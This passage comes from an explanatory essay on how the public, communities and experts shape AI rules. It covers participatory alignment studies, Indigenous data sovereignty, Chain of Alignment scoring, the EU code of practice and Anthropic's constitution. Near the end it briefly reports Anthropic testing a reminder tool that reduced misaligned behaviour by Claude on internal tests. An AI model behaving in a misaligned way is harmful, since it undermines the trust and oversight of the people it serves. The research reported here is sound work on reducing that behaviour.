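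The test left out much of the civil-society groups' advice. The groups wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, reassure people without being prescriptive and take account of a user's family situation. The test allowed only one reply to each question, so it couldn't measure whether a chatbot asked good follow-up questions. The researchers reduced the advice to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. None of these mentions family or culture, although the judges could still take them into account.

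One group had favoured a reassuring answer even if it was slightly too optimistic, while another had wanted complete facts with references. A patient frightened by a diagnosis might well prefer reassurance, but Samiksha's criteria include no rule for choosing between the two.

The workers were between 19 and 36. Nearly all had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They knew the languages and many of the family dilemmas, but a rural patient who has never used a chatbot might ask about different things.

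### Letting each person's priorities vote

WeBuildAI (Lee et al., 2019) addressed the problem of translation earlier by helping each participant build a small computer model of their own priorities, so researchers did not have to interpret what people said. The system then counted each model's output as a vote on every decision.

412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries. An algorithm had to recommend which organisation should get each donation. Sending food to the nearest pantry saves driving time, but a more distant one may need it more. Three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers supplied the data, according to *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the project's researchers.

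Many participants compared pairs of possible recipients, some up to 100 times, and the researchers' software learned a rule to fit each person's choices. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which describes related work, reports that these rules predicted people's choices about 90% of the time.

When a donation arrived, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with the Borda count. With three options, a model's first choice gets two points, its second gets one and its third gets none. Suppose ten models rank three pantries:

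| Number of models | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | North | East | West |
| 3 | West | East | North |
| 3 | East | West | North |

North gets 4 × 2 = 8 points. East gets 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13, and West gets 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9. East wins because every model ranks it first or second. If only first choices counted, North would win with four votes, even though six of the ten models rank it last.

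The result still depends on who takes part. Suppose the four models that favour North belong to volunteers who would rather not drive far. With ten such volunteers instead of four, North would get 20 points and East 19, although nobody had changed their mind. The designers therefore have to decide how much each group should count, which the Borda count doesn't determine.

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on past donations. The algorithm distributed the donations more equitably than the charity's human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants trusted it and were confident that their models represented them. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. These results are impressive for one charity, but a test on past data can't show how pantries and drivers would react once the algorithm was in use.

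*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* objects to collecting individual preferences in this way. The paper uses school assignment to argue that such methods can hold back social justice, and it calls for more expressive forms of participation. Ranking five schools doesn't let a parent ask why four of them are bad. Similarly, a pantry's representative could influence where 412 Food Rescue sent a donation, but comparing pairs of pantries gave nobody a way to propose hiring more drivers.

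*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes that contributors to an AI system built from many smaller models could let those models vote by Borda count. In the experiments, however, the researchers assembled and ran everything centrally.

### What gets lost along the way

Each method requires someone to turn what people say into something a developer can use, and each loses something different:

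| Method | Where participants start | What comes out | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | Sample answers that researchers picked | Rules | The particular fact behind a comment |
| CALMA | Their own conversations with a model | Qualities to judge it by | How much of each quality people want |
| Co-Constructing Alignment | Diaries of unsuitable answers | Goals and sketches of controls | How a control would change the model |
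| AI Value Map | A mock-up of a product | Design requirements | How strict a limit people wanted |
| Samiksha | Health topics from civil-society groups | Test questions and ratings | Advice that doesn't fit a single reply |
| WeBuildAI | Pairs of possible decisions | A voting model for each person | Options that nobody offered them |

Unlike Anthropic's wiki-survey, none of these starts from principles. A company can put a principle in a constitution almost unchanged. But a principle such as "be impartial" reveals little about what its author has in mind, whereas someone reacting to a real answer usually also gives a reason.

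Open conversation is most useful before anyone has decided what to build, when people can still say that they don't want the product. Sample answers are better for improving an existing chatbot. Comparing cases works well for an organisation that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, such as 412 Food Rescue, because participants don't have to put their priorities into words. A rule that fits a hundred of someone's choices is also easier to check than one inferred from a single remark.

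### Small groups and strong facilitators

Groups as small as 11 African Americans or 30 residents of Los Angeles County can reveal many of the problems in a wider community, though critics can fairly question how far their findings generalize. If a fault affects 20% of a community and researchers pick 11 members at random, the chance that at least one of them has experienced it is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%. For a fault that affects 5%, the chance falls to about 43%. A small group will therefore find most common problems but miss many rare ones. Real focus groups do somewhat worse because their members aren't a random sample.

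As with California's open call, participants don't have to be typical to reveal a problem. Bergman and colleagues similarly defend their study as a source of detailed insights that other researchers can test and extend. They don't describe their rules as complete.

This defence doesn't work when a developer claims that a community has approved a rule. Eleven people can't settle a disagreement among tens of millions, and nobody chose these eleven to speak for the rest. Such a claim would need a much larger sample, or representatives the community had selected.

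The evidence that facilitators influence the results is strong, and much of it comes from the researchers themselves. After Samiksha's team gave workers an example about snakebite, the workers produced several questions about rat bites. In CALMA, participants at first labelled parts of answers "introduction" or "conclusion", and produced labels about values only after the researchers changed the training. Lee and colleagues found that the way people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed.

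Removing the facilitator wouldn't solve this, as the CALMA labels show. People need some explanation of an unfamiliar task, and the most confident members may take over an unguided discussion. Researchers can instead make their influence easier to see and correct, as CALMA does by using unrelated examples and the AI Value Map does by recording the evidence behind each requirement. If several teams wrote rules from the same transcripts, researchers could also see how much the rules depend on who writes them.

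Researchers can check the result most directly by showing it to participants. CALMA's participants wrote their own definitions and then rated how much they agreed with the group's final versions. STELA relied on outside experts to check the wording of its rules, but experts can more easily confirm that a rule resembles a comment than tell whether the person who made the comment would accept the rule. In Los Angeles, the researchers could describe the consent requirement to residents and ask whether it would stop them worrying about insurers.

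## Giving communities control over data and systems

If the Los Angeles residents approved the consent requirement and the developer built it into the app, a company that later bought the app could still remove the requirement, and the residents couldn't stop it. Advocates of community control think this lack of control is the main weakness of only asking people for their values. They want communities to have authority over a system for as long as it runs, including the power to refuse a use of their data, block an update or shut the system down.

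One reason to give communities control is that AI systems keep changing. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* points out that developers retrain and expand their systems long after the design workshops end, and each change involves new decisions. The workshops can even make matters worse, because a developer can cite them to justify a system that the community no longer influences.

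Many Indigenous peoples also have long experience of outsiders taking their knowledge. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) describes centuries of this exploitation, often without consent, compensation or recognition. Some communities now withhold knowledge to protect it, which can stop them passing it on to their own members. Indigenous advocates also appeal to self-determination, the right of a people to run its own affairs. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises these peoples' right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions, and their intellectual property over it.

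These arguments don't apply equally to every community. Tribes have their own laws and often treaties, while chatbot users have neither. Disabled people can cite a history of others misusing their photographs, but usually not a right to self-government. The argument from change applies to anyone a system affects, but a regulator could also monitor a system as it changes, so this argument isn't enough on its own to justify community control.

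### The CARE principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, the best-known statement of Indigenous data rights, came out of a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. They were a response to the open-data movement, whose FAIR principles call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A database of a tribe's medical records could meet all four standards even if no one in the tribe knew it existed.

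CARE covers the people data describes and the purposes the data serves. The requirements below follow the CARE page from LINCS, a Canadian research-data project. The examples are invented.

| Principle | Requirement | Example for an archive of recorded speech |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Data systems enable fair outcomes for Indigenous peoples | Income from a transcription tool pays for language teaching |
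| Authority to control | Others recognise Indigenous peoples' rights over their data and strengthen their authority over it | The tribe can turn down a company's request for recordings |
| Responsibility | People who work with the data build respectful relationships and make sure it supports self-determination | Developers report back to the speakers' families |
| Ethics | Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing are the main concern | Sacred recitations stay out of the training data, even if they would improve accuracy |

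In *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), the alliance calls CARE a minimum standard for all Indigenous data, including data that outsiders have already collected. Where a people has its own rules, those come first. First Nations in Canada, for example, already had rules called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Local rules matter because CARE doesn't settle who within a people should exercise the group's authority.

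### Who holds the Māori recordings

Te Hiku Media started as a Māori radio station in 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) in New Zealand's Far North. It had thousands of hours of recordings, many of native speakers. Transcribing them by hand was slow, so it set out to teach computers te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, according to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92% accurate for te reo and 82% accurate for bilingual speech (*Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values*, 2026).

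Te Hiku Media regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and named its Kaitiakitanga licence after the Māori word for guardianship. Under the licence, Māori custom governs both the data and any tools made from it, and benefits must go back to the people the data came from. Te Hiku doesn't release the data openly and considers each request for access according to custom. Its terms for Kaituhi, its transcription tool, also forbid using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that rule, a rival could use the tool's transcripts to train a competing model.

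Te Hiku opposes open release partly for economic reasons. It argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so publishing the data would mainly help outsiders. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reports that Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. Te Hiku accepts similar limits on recordings that others supply to it. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, lists conditions that include no financial gain from access and no reuse beyond what the parties have agreed.

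A newer project began outside the tribes, at the University of Waikato. Its leader, the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan, built a synthetic voice from recordings of one woman. Keegan told 1News in *What is real?* (2025) that the law treats a speaker as giving up the right to their voice, whereas Māori would ask who its guardian is. He decided not to release the model publicly and began discussing guardianship with the woman's three iwi. In November 2026, the technologist Amber Craig argued more broadly that people should steward information rather than own it, and keep it away from companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

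Te Hiku accused Lionbridge, a translation company that wanted to digitise te reo, of digital colonisation, but not all Māori agree. Taiuru, in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, replies that te reo is an official language that campaigners fought to have everyone use, and that no person or tribe owns it. Taiuru also sees a conflict of interest, since Te Hiku and Lionbridge were competing to digitise te reo. But Taiuru doesn't side with Lionbridge either, and regards computerised voice recognition of te reo as colonisation whoever builds it.

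Te Hiku does have a conflict of interest, but it could still be right about Lionbridge. The five iwi that own Te Hiku can also hold it to account, which no Māori group can do with a foreign company. Their ownership gives Te Hiku good authority over its own archive, but much less over what other Māori do with the language.

### Masakhane's more open model

Masakhane, an online community that works on African languages, gives its members control over the research but much less control over how others use the results. More than 400 people from over 20 countries have taken part. Birhane and colleagues report that it set no entry requirements and that members moved freely between tasks such as contributing sentences and building models. Members also voted on public meeting agendas and checked the translations themselves. One project produced 46 machine translation benchmarks, from English into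 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

Because Masakhane shares its work, a company with more computing power could use it to improve commercial products and give nothing back. Birhane and colleagues worry that such companies could then become the recognised authorities on African languages.

Te Hiku's licence reduces that risk, but someone has to consider every request, whereas a student in Lagos can start building on Masakhane's translations immediately. Many of the 39 languages probably have no organisation like Te Hiku to grant permission, so a stricter licence might have prevented much of the work.

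### A commons or a trust

Elinor Ostrom won the Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities can manage shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Suppose ten families fish a lake that replaces 100 fish a week. If each family takes ten, the stock lasts. A family that takes 20 keeps all the extra fish but shares the damage with the other nine, so everyone is tempted to overfish. Ostrom found communities that had prevented this by making their own rules and monitoring each other, which many economists had thought only private ownership or government control could do.

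In an AI commons, a community would own data or a system together, set the rules for its use, receive the benefits and keep governing it for as long as it remained in use. A data trust gives control to a trustee, who must act in the beneficiaries' best interests. If a hospital wanted to train a diagnostic tool on villagers' recordings, a trustee would decide whether that was good for the villagers. In a commons, the villagers or their council would decide, and they could refuse for reasons a trustee would find unconvincing. A data cooperative, in which members pool their data and vote on its use, is closer to a commons.

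A trustee can act quickly and has a clear duty, but trusts face legal obstacles. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) notes that under the EU's data protection law, people can't transfer to a trustee their rights to move or erase their data. Trusts could also reinforce inequalities of power, according to research the paper cites from South Africa, where official regulators lack resources.

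Data also differs from fish in that copying a recording leaves the original intact, so the community needs rules about how recordings are used and who profits, rather than rationing. This makes a commons harder to run, because such rules are difficult to police. A village can't see whether a company has trained a model on its recordings in the way that a farmer can see a neighbour open an irrigation gate at night.

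### Councils in Malawi and archives in the Philippines

The OECD guest post, written by someone who works on the projects, describes two attempts to put these ideas into practice. In Malawi, a New York University team and local partners are building a system that lets people report crises by voice. They designed it so that community councils oversee data practices, model updates and deployment decisions. In the Philippines, the team is working with Kalinga State University to let communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge.

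The councils oversee most of the decisions that developers usually make alone after launch. Their power depends on whether "oversee" means a veto or only consultation. The post argues for binding power, but that power won't be tested until a council rejects something the engineers want.

Councils need money for travel, translation and members' time, and in Malawi these costs exceed a typical AI development budget. For example, a hypothetical council that pays 12 members $20 each and two interpreters $60 each would spend $360 per monthly meeting, or $21,600 over five years. That could easily be more than a small team spent adapting an existing model. According to the post, however, people may reject or abandon a system they don't trust, so a cheaper project could waste its whole budget.

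It calls both projects early experiments. It is still unclear whether this kind of governance works in poor areas during a crisis, or what to do when a council is too slow. The post suggests separating urgent decisions from those that only seem urgent to engineers. A council could also agree on emergency rules in advance, as one proposal for citizens' assemblies recommends. During a flood, staff could then add a new district to the system immediately and ask the council to review the decision within a month.

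### Three disability organisations write their own licences

A licence takes less work to set up than a council because an organisation can attach one to a dataset without creating a new institution. Choksi and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, tried this with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments. Each had to assemble 400 photographs to show AI developers what good representation looks like. The organisations had reason to be careful, since people have used image generators to create fake influencers with Down's syndrome who sell sexual content.

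The researchers interviewed each organisation's project leader for about 90 minutes and taught all three about licensing in a webinar. In a separate hour-long session, each leader then chose between two standard Creative Commons licences, one that lets people use the data however they like and one that requires them to give credit and share any adaptations on the same terms. All three chose the second, then added their own permissions, bans and statements of values.

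| Organisation | Uses it was open to | Uses it opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments | Research, AI training, better accessibility, possibly newspapers | Modified photographs, surveillance, pornography, posts on social media |
| Organisation with the most permissive terms | Media, research, education, AI development, possibly commercial use | Surveillance, discriminatory profiling, re-identification, stigmatising content |
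| Organisation for people with dwarfism | Fair inclusion in images of disability and diversity | Media, for-profit companies, and any pharmaceutical or entertainment setting |

Past experience explains much of the disagreement. The Kenyan organisation works with many children and knew of people turning photographs of disabled people into memes. The dwarfism organisation had long refused to let its materials be used to market treatments. Its licence states that members "do not wish to be altered or changed" and forbids uses including wrestling and circus performances.

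A standard licence couldn't have expressed these differences, but some of the added terms work against the project's purpose. For-profit companies make most of the popular image generators, so the dwarfism organisation's ban on for-profit use leaves its photographs little chance to improve the pictures those generators produce. The Kenyan organisation allowed AI training but banned modification, which could leave a developer unsure whether cropping a photograph for training breaches the licence. The standard licence to which these terms were added allows modification and commercial use, so a court might have to decide which terms prevail.

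The leaders were more worried about enforcement. The Kenyan leader asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would comply, and who would check. The organisation itself could do this, or Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence can't stop someone who ignores it. They recommend that such websites keep records of access and let communities request takedowns.

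The leaders also had little say over the most basic decision, whether to publish their organisations' datasets openly. The project paid the organisations for their time and asked them to publish, so the exercise was about the terms of release. Te Hiku, by contrast, refused open release altogether, which was the most important use of its authority.

### Who speaks for the community

In practice, community control means control by particular people, who may use it for their own benefit or for someone else's. Birhane and colleagues recall that in the 1920s, British administrators in Africa governed through traditional chiefs and then presented colonial rule as participation.

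Informal power can be harder to spot. In the dwarfism organisation, an elected board has the final say over the national conference, but people join the committee that runs it largely through personal connections. That committee moved members' registration data to a system the board couldn't access. The licensing study had a similar weakness, because it relied on one leader from each of three organisations, only two of whom belonged to the communities they represented. The leader of the dwarfism organisation worried about leading the community "astray".

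In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) observes that no single body represents Māori in New Zealand and that most iwi (tribes) don't elect representatives. Taiuru therefore adapts Te Hiku's licence so that families, clans, tribes and other Māori organisations can each control their own data. This keeps decisions close to the people they affect, but claims can overlap. For example, a grandmother's family, clan and tribe may disagree about who can hear her recorded story. Taiuru's principles also allow collective rights to override an individual's in some contexts, which is worrying for anyone who disagrees with the group.

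Defenders of community control can reply that a company holding the data usually has no mandate from the community. The guest post adds that commons governance exposes unequal representation, including by gender, age and ethnicity, which pressures the community to address it. These are good reasons to move control from a company to a community, but they don't help a member whom the council ignores. Published minutes, reserved seats and a right to withdraw one's own recordings would give that member some protection.

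### Law, money and the underlying model

In most countries, it is unclear whether a community can legally own data. Context reports that companies have no legal obligation to compensate communities for their data or give them access to it. Te Hiku's licence works around this by requiring anyone who wants access to accept its terms. A New Zealand government lab uses the same licence by default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. But agreements give a community little control over a company that never asks for access and collects similar material elsewhere.

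Funding is uncertain even for successful projects, and even when funders set no conditions. Te Hiku built its speech tools with government grants, and in 2019 it was the only community-led project outside a university to win money from a national data science programme. The Waikato voice model received unrestricted funding from Google, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026), and a Wellington company donated hosting and computing power for one year.

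The guest post recommends that donors budget for governance as a running cost from the start. That would prevent some projects from collapsing when a grant ends, but the council would still depend on the donor. Te Hiku probably benefits from also being a radio station, with an audience and a purpose that don't depend on any one AI project.

The most difficult problem is that few communities control the underlying model. Te Hiku could build its own speech recogniser because the task was narrow and a few hundred hours of recordings were enough. Neither Te Hiku nor the councils in Malawi could afford to train a leading general-purpose model, and refusing to share data doesn't stop others from building one. Te Hiku's refusals protected its archive, but OpenAI and Google still built tools that speak te reo. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that these tools pronounce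 the language so badly that no proficient speakers can have been involved.

Communities still have some influence over models that others build. A company that wants its model to pronounce a language well may eventually need fluent speakers, who can set conditions for their help. A community can also adapt a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own computers, where the original developer can't change it.

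Public contracts are another option. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, proposes that cities write audits, periodic re-approval and expiry dates into their contracts for AI systems in public space. The city would hold these powers, so residents would still need a way to make it use them. A community council could ask for similar terms, but it would also need a guarantee that the supplier will keep the old version running. Otherwise, vetoing an update would mean losing the service.

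## Relying on domain experts and practitioners

One argument for having experts draft the rules for AI systems is that a rule works only if the people who write it correctly predict what will happen when others follow it. That depends on facts about medicine, schools, policing or software that most people have never had a reason to learn. For example, a community council with a veto over a software update needs to know what the update would do, but most of its members won't be able to tell by reading it.

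Practitioners are especially useful because they know how a sensible rule fails in practice. Suppose a city requires an officer to review every match from its face-recognition software before anyone acts on it. Most residents would support this, but a sergeant might point out that the software produces 400 matches a day, so one officer working an eight-hour shift without a break would have 72 seconds for each. The officer would probably approve nearly all of them. A teacher could similarly object to a rule that homework chatbots must never reveal an answer, since a pupil who has finished an exercise may need to check their answer.

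Advocates of cross-sector drafting want people from companies, universities, public services and charities to write a single text together, because each tends to catch mistakes the others miss. For example, the sergeant knows about the 72 seconds but may not know that the supplier could halve the number of matches by changing a setting.

Critics object that knowing a rule's effects doesn't give anyone special authority to judge whether those effects are worth having. Suppose a chatbot could alert a relative whenever a user seemed to be in a mental-health crisis. A psychiatrist estimates that among 10,000 such users, the alerts would lead 300 more to get treatment and would expose the private conversations of 900 to someone they had chosen not to tell. The psychiatrist is the right person to make that estimate, but patients and parents have as much right to judge whether 300 treatments justify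 900 exposures. Professions also have their own priorities, and a doctor may put health ahead of privacy without noticing that this is a choice.

### The public sets the goals and experts write the rules

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tried a method in which the public sets objectives, experts write rules they expect to achieve them, and a language model scores a chatbot's answers against the rules.

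Konya and colleagues explain the need for experts with an imaginary member of the public, Alice, who is choosing between chatbot answers to a user in a health crisis. Alice wants the user to survive, so she picks the answer that seems most likely to help. She has no medical training and may pick the wrong one, and her choice would then record a bad prediction as if it were a value. Two people who both want the user to survive can also appear to disagree about values when they only disagree about medicine. Konya and colleagues call this "normative-empirical conflation", and it affects any method that asks the public to rate answers.

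They also see a problem with the principles in Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the US public. A model that has to choose the answer with "the most good qualities" must decide for itself what is good, which takes that decision away from the public.

The researchers tested their method on three types of mental-health conversation: requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk cases. About 300 people discussed the subject on Remesh, an online platform, and GPT-4 turned their most widely supported statements into draft objectives. Seven mental-health experts spent two hours improving the drafts. Another group of about 300 people then voted on them. Together, the two groups of about 300 were representative of the US public. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% across different sections of the public.

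The researchers measured support across groups by scoring each statement on its support in the group that liked it least. If every group supports a statement equally, its score stays the same however many groups there are, unlike in Polis's group-aware consensus. But a single group with few members in the sample can determine the score.

Each type of conversation ended up with five to seven good outcomes to aim for, five to seven bad ones to avoid, and five to seven values to respect along the way. The experts then helped to write between 9 and 27 rules for each type. The main results were:

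| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Public support for each set of objectives | 96% to 98% (±2 points) |
| Support in the least favourable group, by age, party, religion and other traits | 92% to 96% (±3 points) |
| Experts' ratings of how well each rule serves the objectives, from −1 to 1 | 0.13 to 0.65, with an average of 0.35 |
| Correlation between the rule-based scores and experts' own ratings of 65 answers | 0.84 |

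Public support is much higher than the 76% an earlier process of this kind achieved for a policy on mental-health chatbots. Konya and colleagues suspect this is because people no longer had to agree on predictions. That may be part of the reason, but objectives are also less specific than policies, so people can support the same one while expecting different things from it. A better test would be to have the same people vote on the experts' finished rules.

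Several experts rated each rule by saying whether it would help, hurt or not affect each objective. The rule's score for an objective is the share of experts who said "help" minus the share who said "hurt", and its overall score is the average across all objectives. The average of 0.35 doesn't necessarily mean the rules are poor, because a rule can be good without helping every objective. If every expert thought a rule helped 6 of 18 objectives and didn't affect the other 12, it would score only 0.33, though it could still be excellent for those six.

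Averaging causes more trouble when objectives conflict. Suppose every expert agrees that alerting a relative would make users safer but violate their privacy, and would affect no other objective. The rule gets +1 for safety and −1 for privacy, which average to zero, the same score as a rule that does nothing. The public had ranked the objectives by preference, but the average weights them equally. The method is supposed to let the public decide questions such as whether safety should outweigh privacy, but here the researchers' formula determines the answer.

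To score a chatbot's answer, another model, GPT-4o, judges how well the answer follows each relevant rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it. The answer's score is the average of these judgments, weighted by the rules' own scores:

score = sum of (how well the answer follows each rule × that rule's score) / sum of the rules' scores

If an answer follows a rule that scores 0.6 and breaks one that scores 0.2, it gets (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

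Mental-health experts judged 65 answers against the objectives without using the formula. The formula's scores correlated strongly with the experts' ratings. When an answer that the experts thought served the objectives was paired with one that they thought did not, the better answer had the higher score about 96% of the time. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that 65 answers is a small number.

They also didn't test whether people in distress were better off after reading high-scoring answers, which is the most important missing evidence for a method that relies on experts to predict effects. Experts both wrote the rules and judged the answers, so if the profession is wrong about what helps, the scores and the ratings could be wrong in the same way.

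Mental health also suits the process, which looked for shared goals, because nearly everyone wants a person in crisis to be safe. The researchers leave conflicting goals to future work. Many people who disagreed with OpenAI's rules on erotica probably did so because they wanted adults to be free to have it, not because they predicted different effects. Better evidence about effects wouldn't have given them a reason to change their minds.

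The researchers suggest that AI systems more capable than people could eventually write the rules in place of the experts. The public would still set the objectives, but few people could then check whether the rules served those objectives.

### Drafting the EU's code of practice

Many of the people who know most about testing large AI models work for the companies that build them, so unlike most psychologists, they have a financial stake in a chatbot's rules. The European Union had to deal with this when it drafted its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

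The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, largely from universities and research institutes. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, including model providers, smaller firms, academics, copyright holders and civil-society groups. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. Participants commented on each draft, and the chairs decided what to change.

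Model providers could also attend dedicated workshops with the chairs during the drafting rounds. The AI Act makes a similar distinction, allowing the AI Office to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". One practical argument for the extra access is that providers know how long a safety test takes and whether anyone can run it, and chairs who didn't ask them might write commitments that no company could keep. But an engineer who says a test is impossible works for a company that would rather not pay for it, and the chairs often couldn't check the claim.

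The risks that companies had to assess changed a good deal between drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, counted large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By the third, in March 2025, companies could choose whether to consider discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. The only four specified risks they had to assess were harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The final code of 10 July 2025 kept these four but also required providers of the most advanced models to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

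Experts could help with part of that decision by estimating, for example, how far one model's bias spreads when thousands of products use it. But someone also had to judge whether widespread unfairness was serious enough to belong on the same list as a biological attack, and an expert in AI testing has no special standing to make that judgment.

Civil-society groups objected to the downgrading of fundamental rights, and copyright holders complained that successive drafts had weakened their protections. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued that the largest companies had privileged access while other participants could often only upvote questions in an online tool.

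Companies complained that the code was too demanding. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The two sides didn't have equal access, so complaints from both don't show that the chairs found the right balance. Publishing each provider's requests next to the resulting edits would have helped outsiders judge whether providers had mostly supplied facts or won concessions in the workshops.

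### A constitution written by staff

In Brussels, people outside the companies at least controlled the text, whereas two Anthropic employees wrote most of the company's January 2026 constitution for Claude. Amanda Askell wrote the majority of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, according to Askell and colleagues, who also credit other people inside and outside the company and several Claude models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the acknowledgements list fifteen outside reviewers, including two Catholic clergy. One is a pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and the other is a bishop with a background in moral theology. Anthropic expects to ask experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology to comment on later versions.

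Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself in a talk at Yale Law School, said the company makes decisions about the document in a "pretty informal" way, with an organisation chart, discussions and "final deciders", as at any private company. He thought this might have to change as such documents become more consequential.

The constitution also uses expertise differently from Chain of Alignment, which turns it into precise rules. Most of the constitution leaves Claude to weigh considerations and use its judgment. Carlsmith argues that attempts to reduce moral common sense to rules usually fail, and that a model forced to follow such rules behaves less intelligently than one that relies on what it already understands. This is plausible for a chatbot that has to deal with every subject, but outsiders can check whether an answer followed a rule much more easily than whether it showed good judgment.

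It also makes an outside expert's influence hard to trace. Carlsmith points out that Claude helps generate its own training data from the constitution, so in practice a word such as "ethical" means roughly what Claude takes it to mean at that stage. Anthropic does not publish the data or all of its training techniques, so a psychologist who persuaded it to rewrite a paragraph might never find out how the change affected Claude.

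Carlsmith doesn't regard expert comment as a substitute for democracy. For democratic control, he would look to elected governments before focus groups or expert panels. He adds that even if US democracy were fully involved, most of the people affected would be left out because they live in other countries.

US law may limit that route. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) agree that these documents are not written democratically, and note that no independent body settles disputes about what they mean. But they argue that the First Amendment would protect much of the documents' content, because identifiable people wrote it to express a company's values. A law that dictated those values would probably fail in court. The government could still require companies to publish their constitutions, refuse to buy models that don't meet its specifications, and regulate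 what the models do. If that is right, American companies will still mostly decide for themselves whose advice to take.

### Asking religious thinkers about character

Anthropic began to take more outside advice in the spring of 2026. In late March, it invited about 15 Christian leaders from churches, universities and business to its headquarters for two days of discussions and a private dinner with senior researchers, according to a Beliefnet (2026) account based on four participants. A meeting in late April added Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants, among others. By 19 May, the company had spoken to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sent representatives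 to a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable with religious leaders in New York.

These guests are unusual experts for a technology company to consult, since religious traditions include many teachings about what people should want. Anthropic says it wants to learn how good character forms and how to make it hold up under pressure, not to match Claude to any one tradition's worldview. Framed that way, the question is largely about means rather than ends, and researchers can test some of the answers.

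Anthropic's researchers tested an idea from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. The group kept returning to the role of a mentor, who can act as an outside conscience when someone is under pressure to betray their own values. The researchers wondered whether a model could use something similar, so they gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments.

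Claude tended to call the tool just before consequential actions, and often mentioned its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, they found "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests. Anthropic gave no figures in its announcement and said it would share more results soon.

In May, the company did not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. The researchers could test this by giving Claude a tool that returned something irrelevant, such as the date. If, for example, misbehaviour fell from 10% to 5% with the reminder and to 6% with the date, most of the benefit would come from the pause. They would also need to rule out the possibility that a tool offering ethical advice leads the model to treat the situation as a test of its ethics.

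Even if the effect holds up, it would show only that the scholars had a useful idea about how to make Claude stick to its commitments. It wouldn't help Anthropic decide what those commitments should be.

Participants were mostly positive. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, says the company had realised its power was outgrowing its "in-house wisdom". He rejects the charge of "ethics washing", which means using religion's moral seriousness to improve a company's reputation, and thinks religious thinkers would quickly have noticed insincerity. But he also recalls that some sessions were awkward and that it was unclear what anyone would do with the information afterwards.

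Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and member of the Baha'i community, attended Anthropic's ethics gathering in April. In Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), Nicholas recalls a discussion of how religious traditions might help train a model to reduce loneliness rather than make it worse. A company selling a chatbot might neglect this goal, because lonely people may use the chatbot more.

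The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is more sceptical. She told Scientific American that judging what companies do, and the incentives their business creates, may be more sensible than trying to work out whether their executives mean what they say. She also worries that religious language about AI can encourage a tribal mentality and give leaders more power to inspire obedience.

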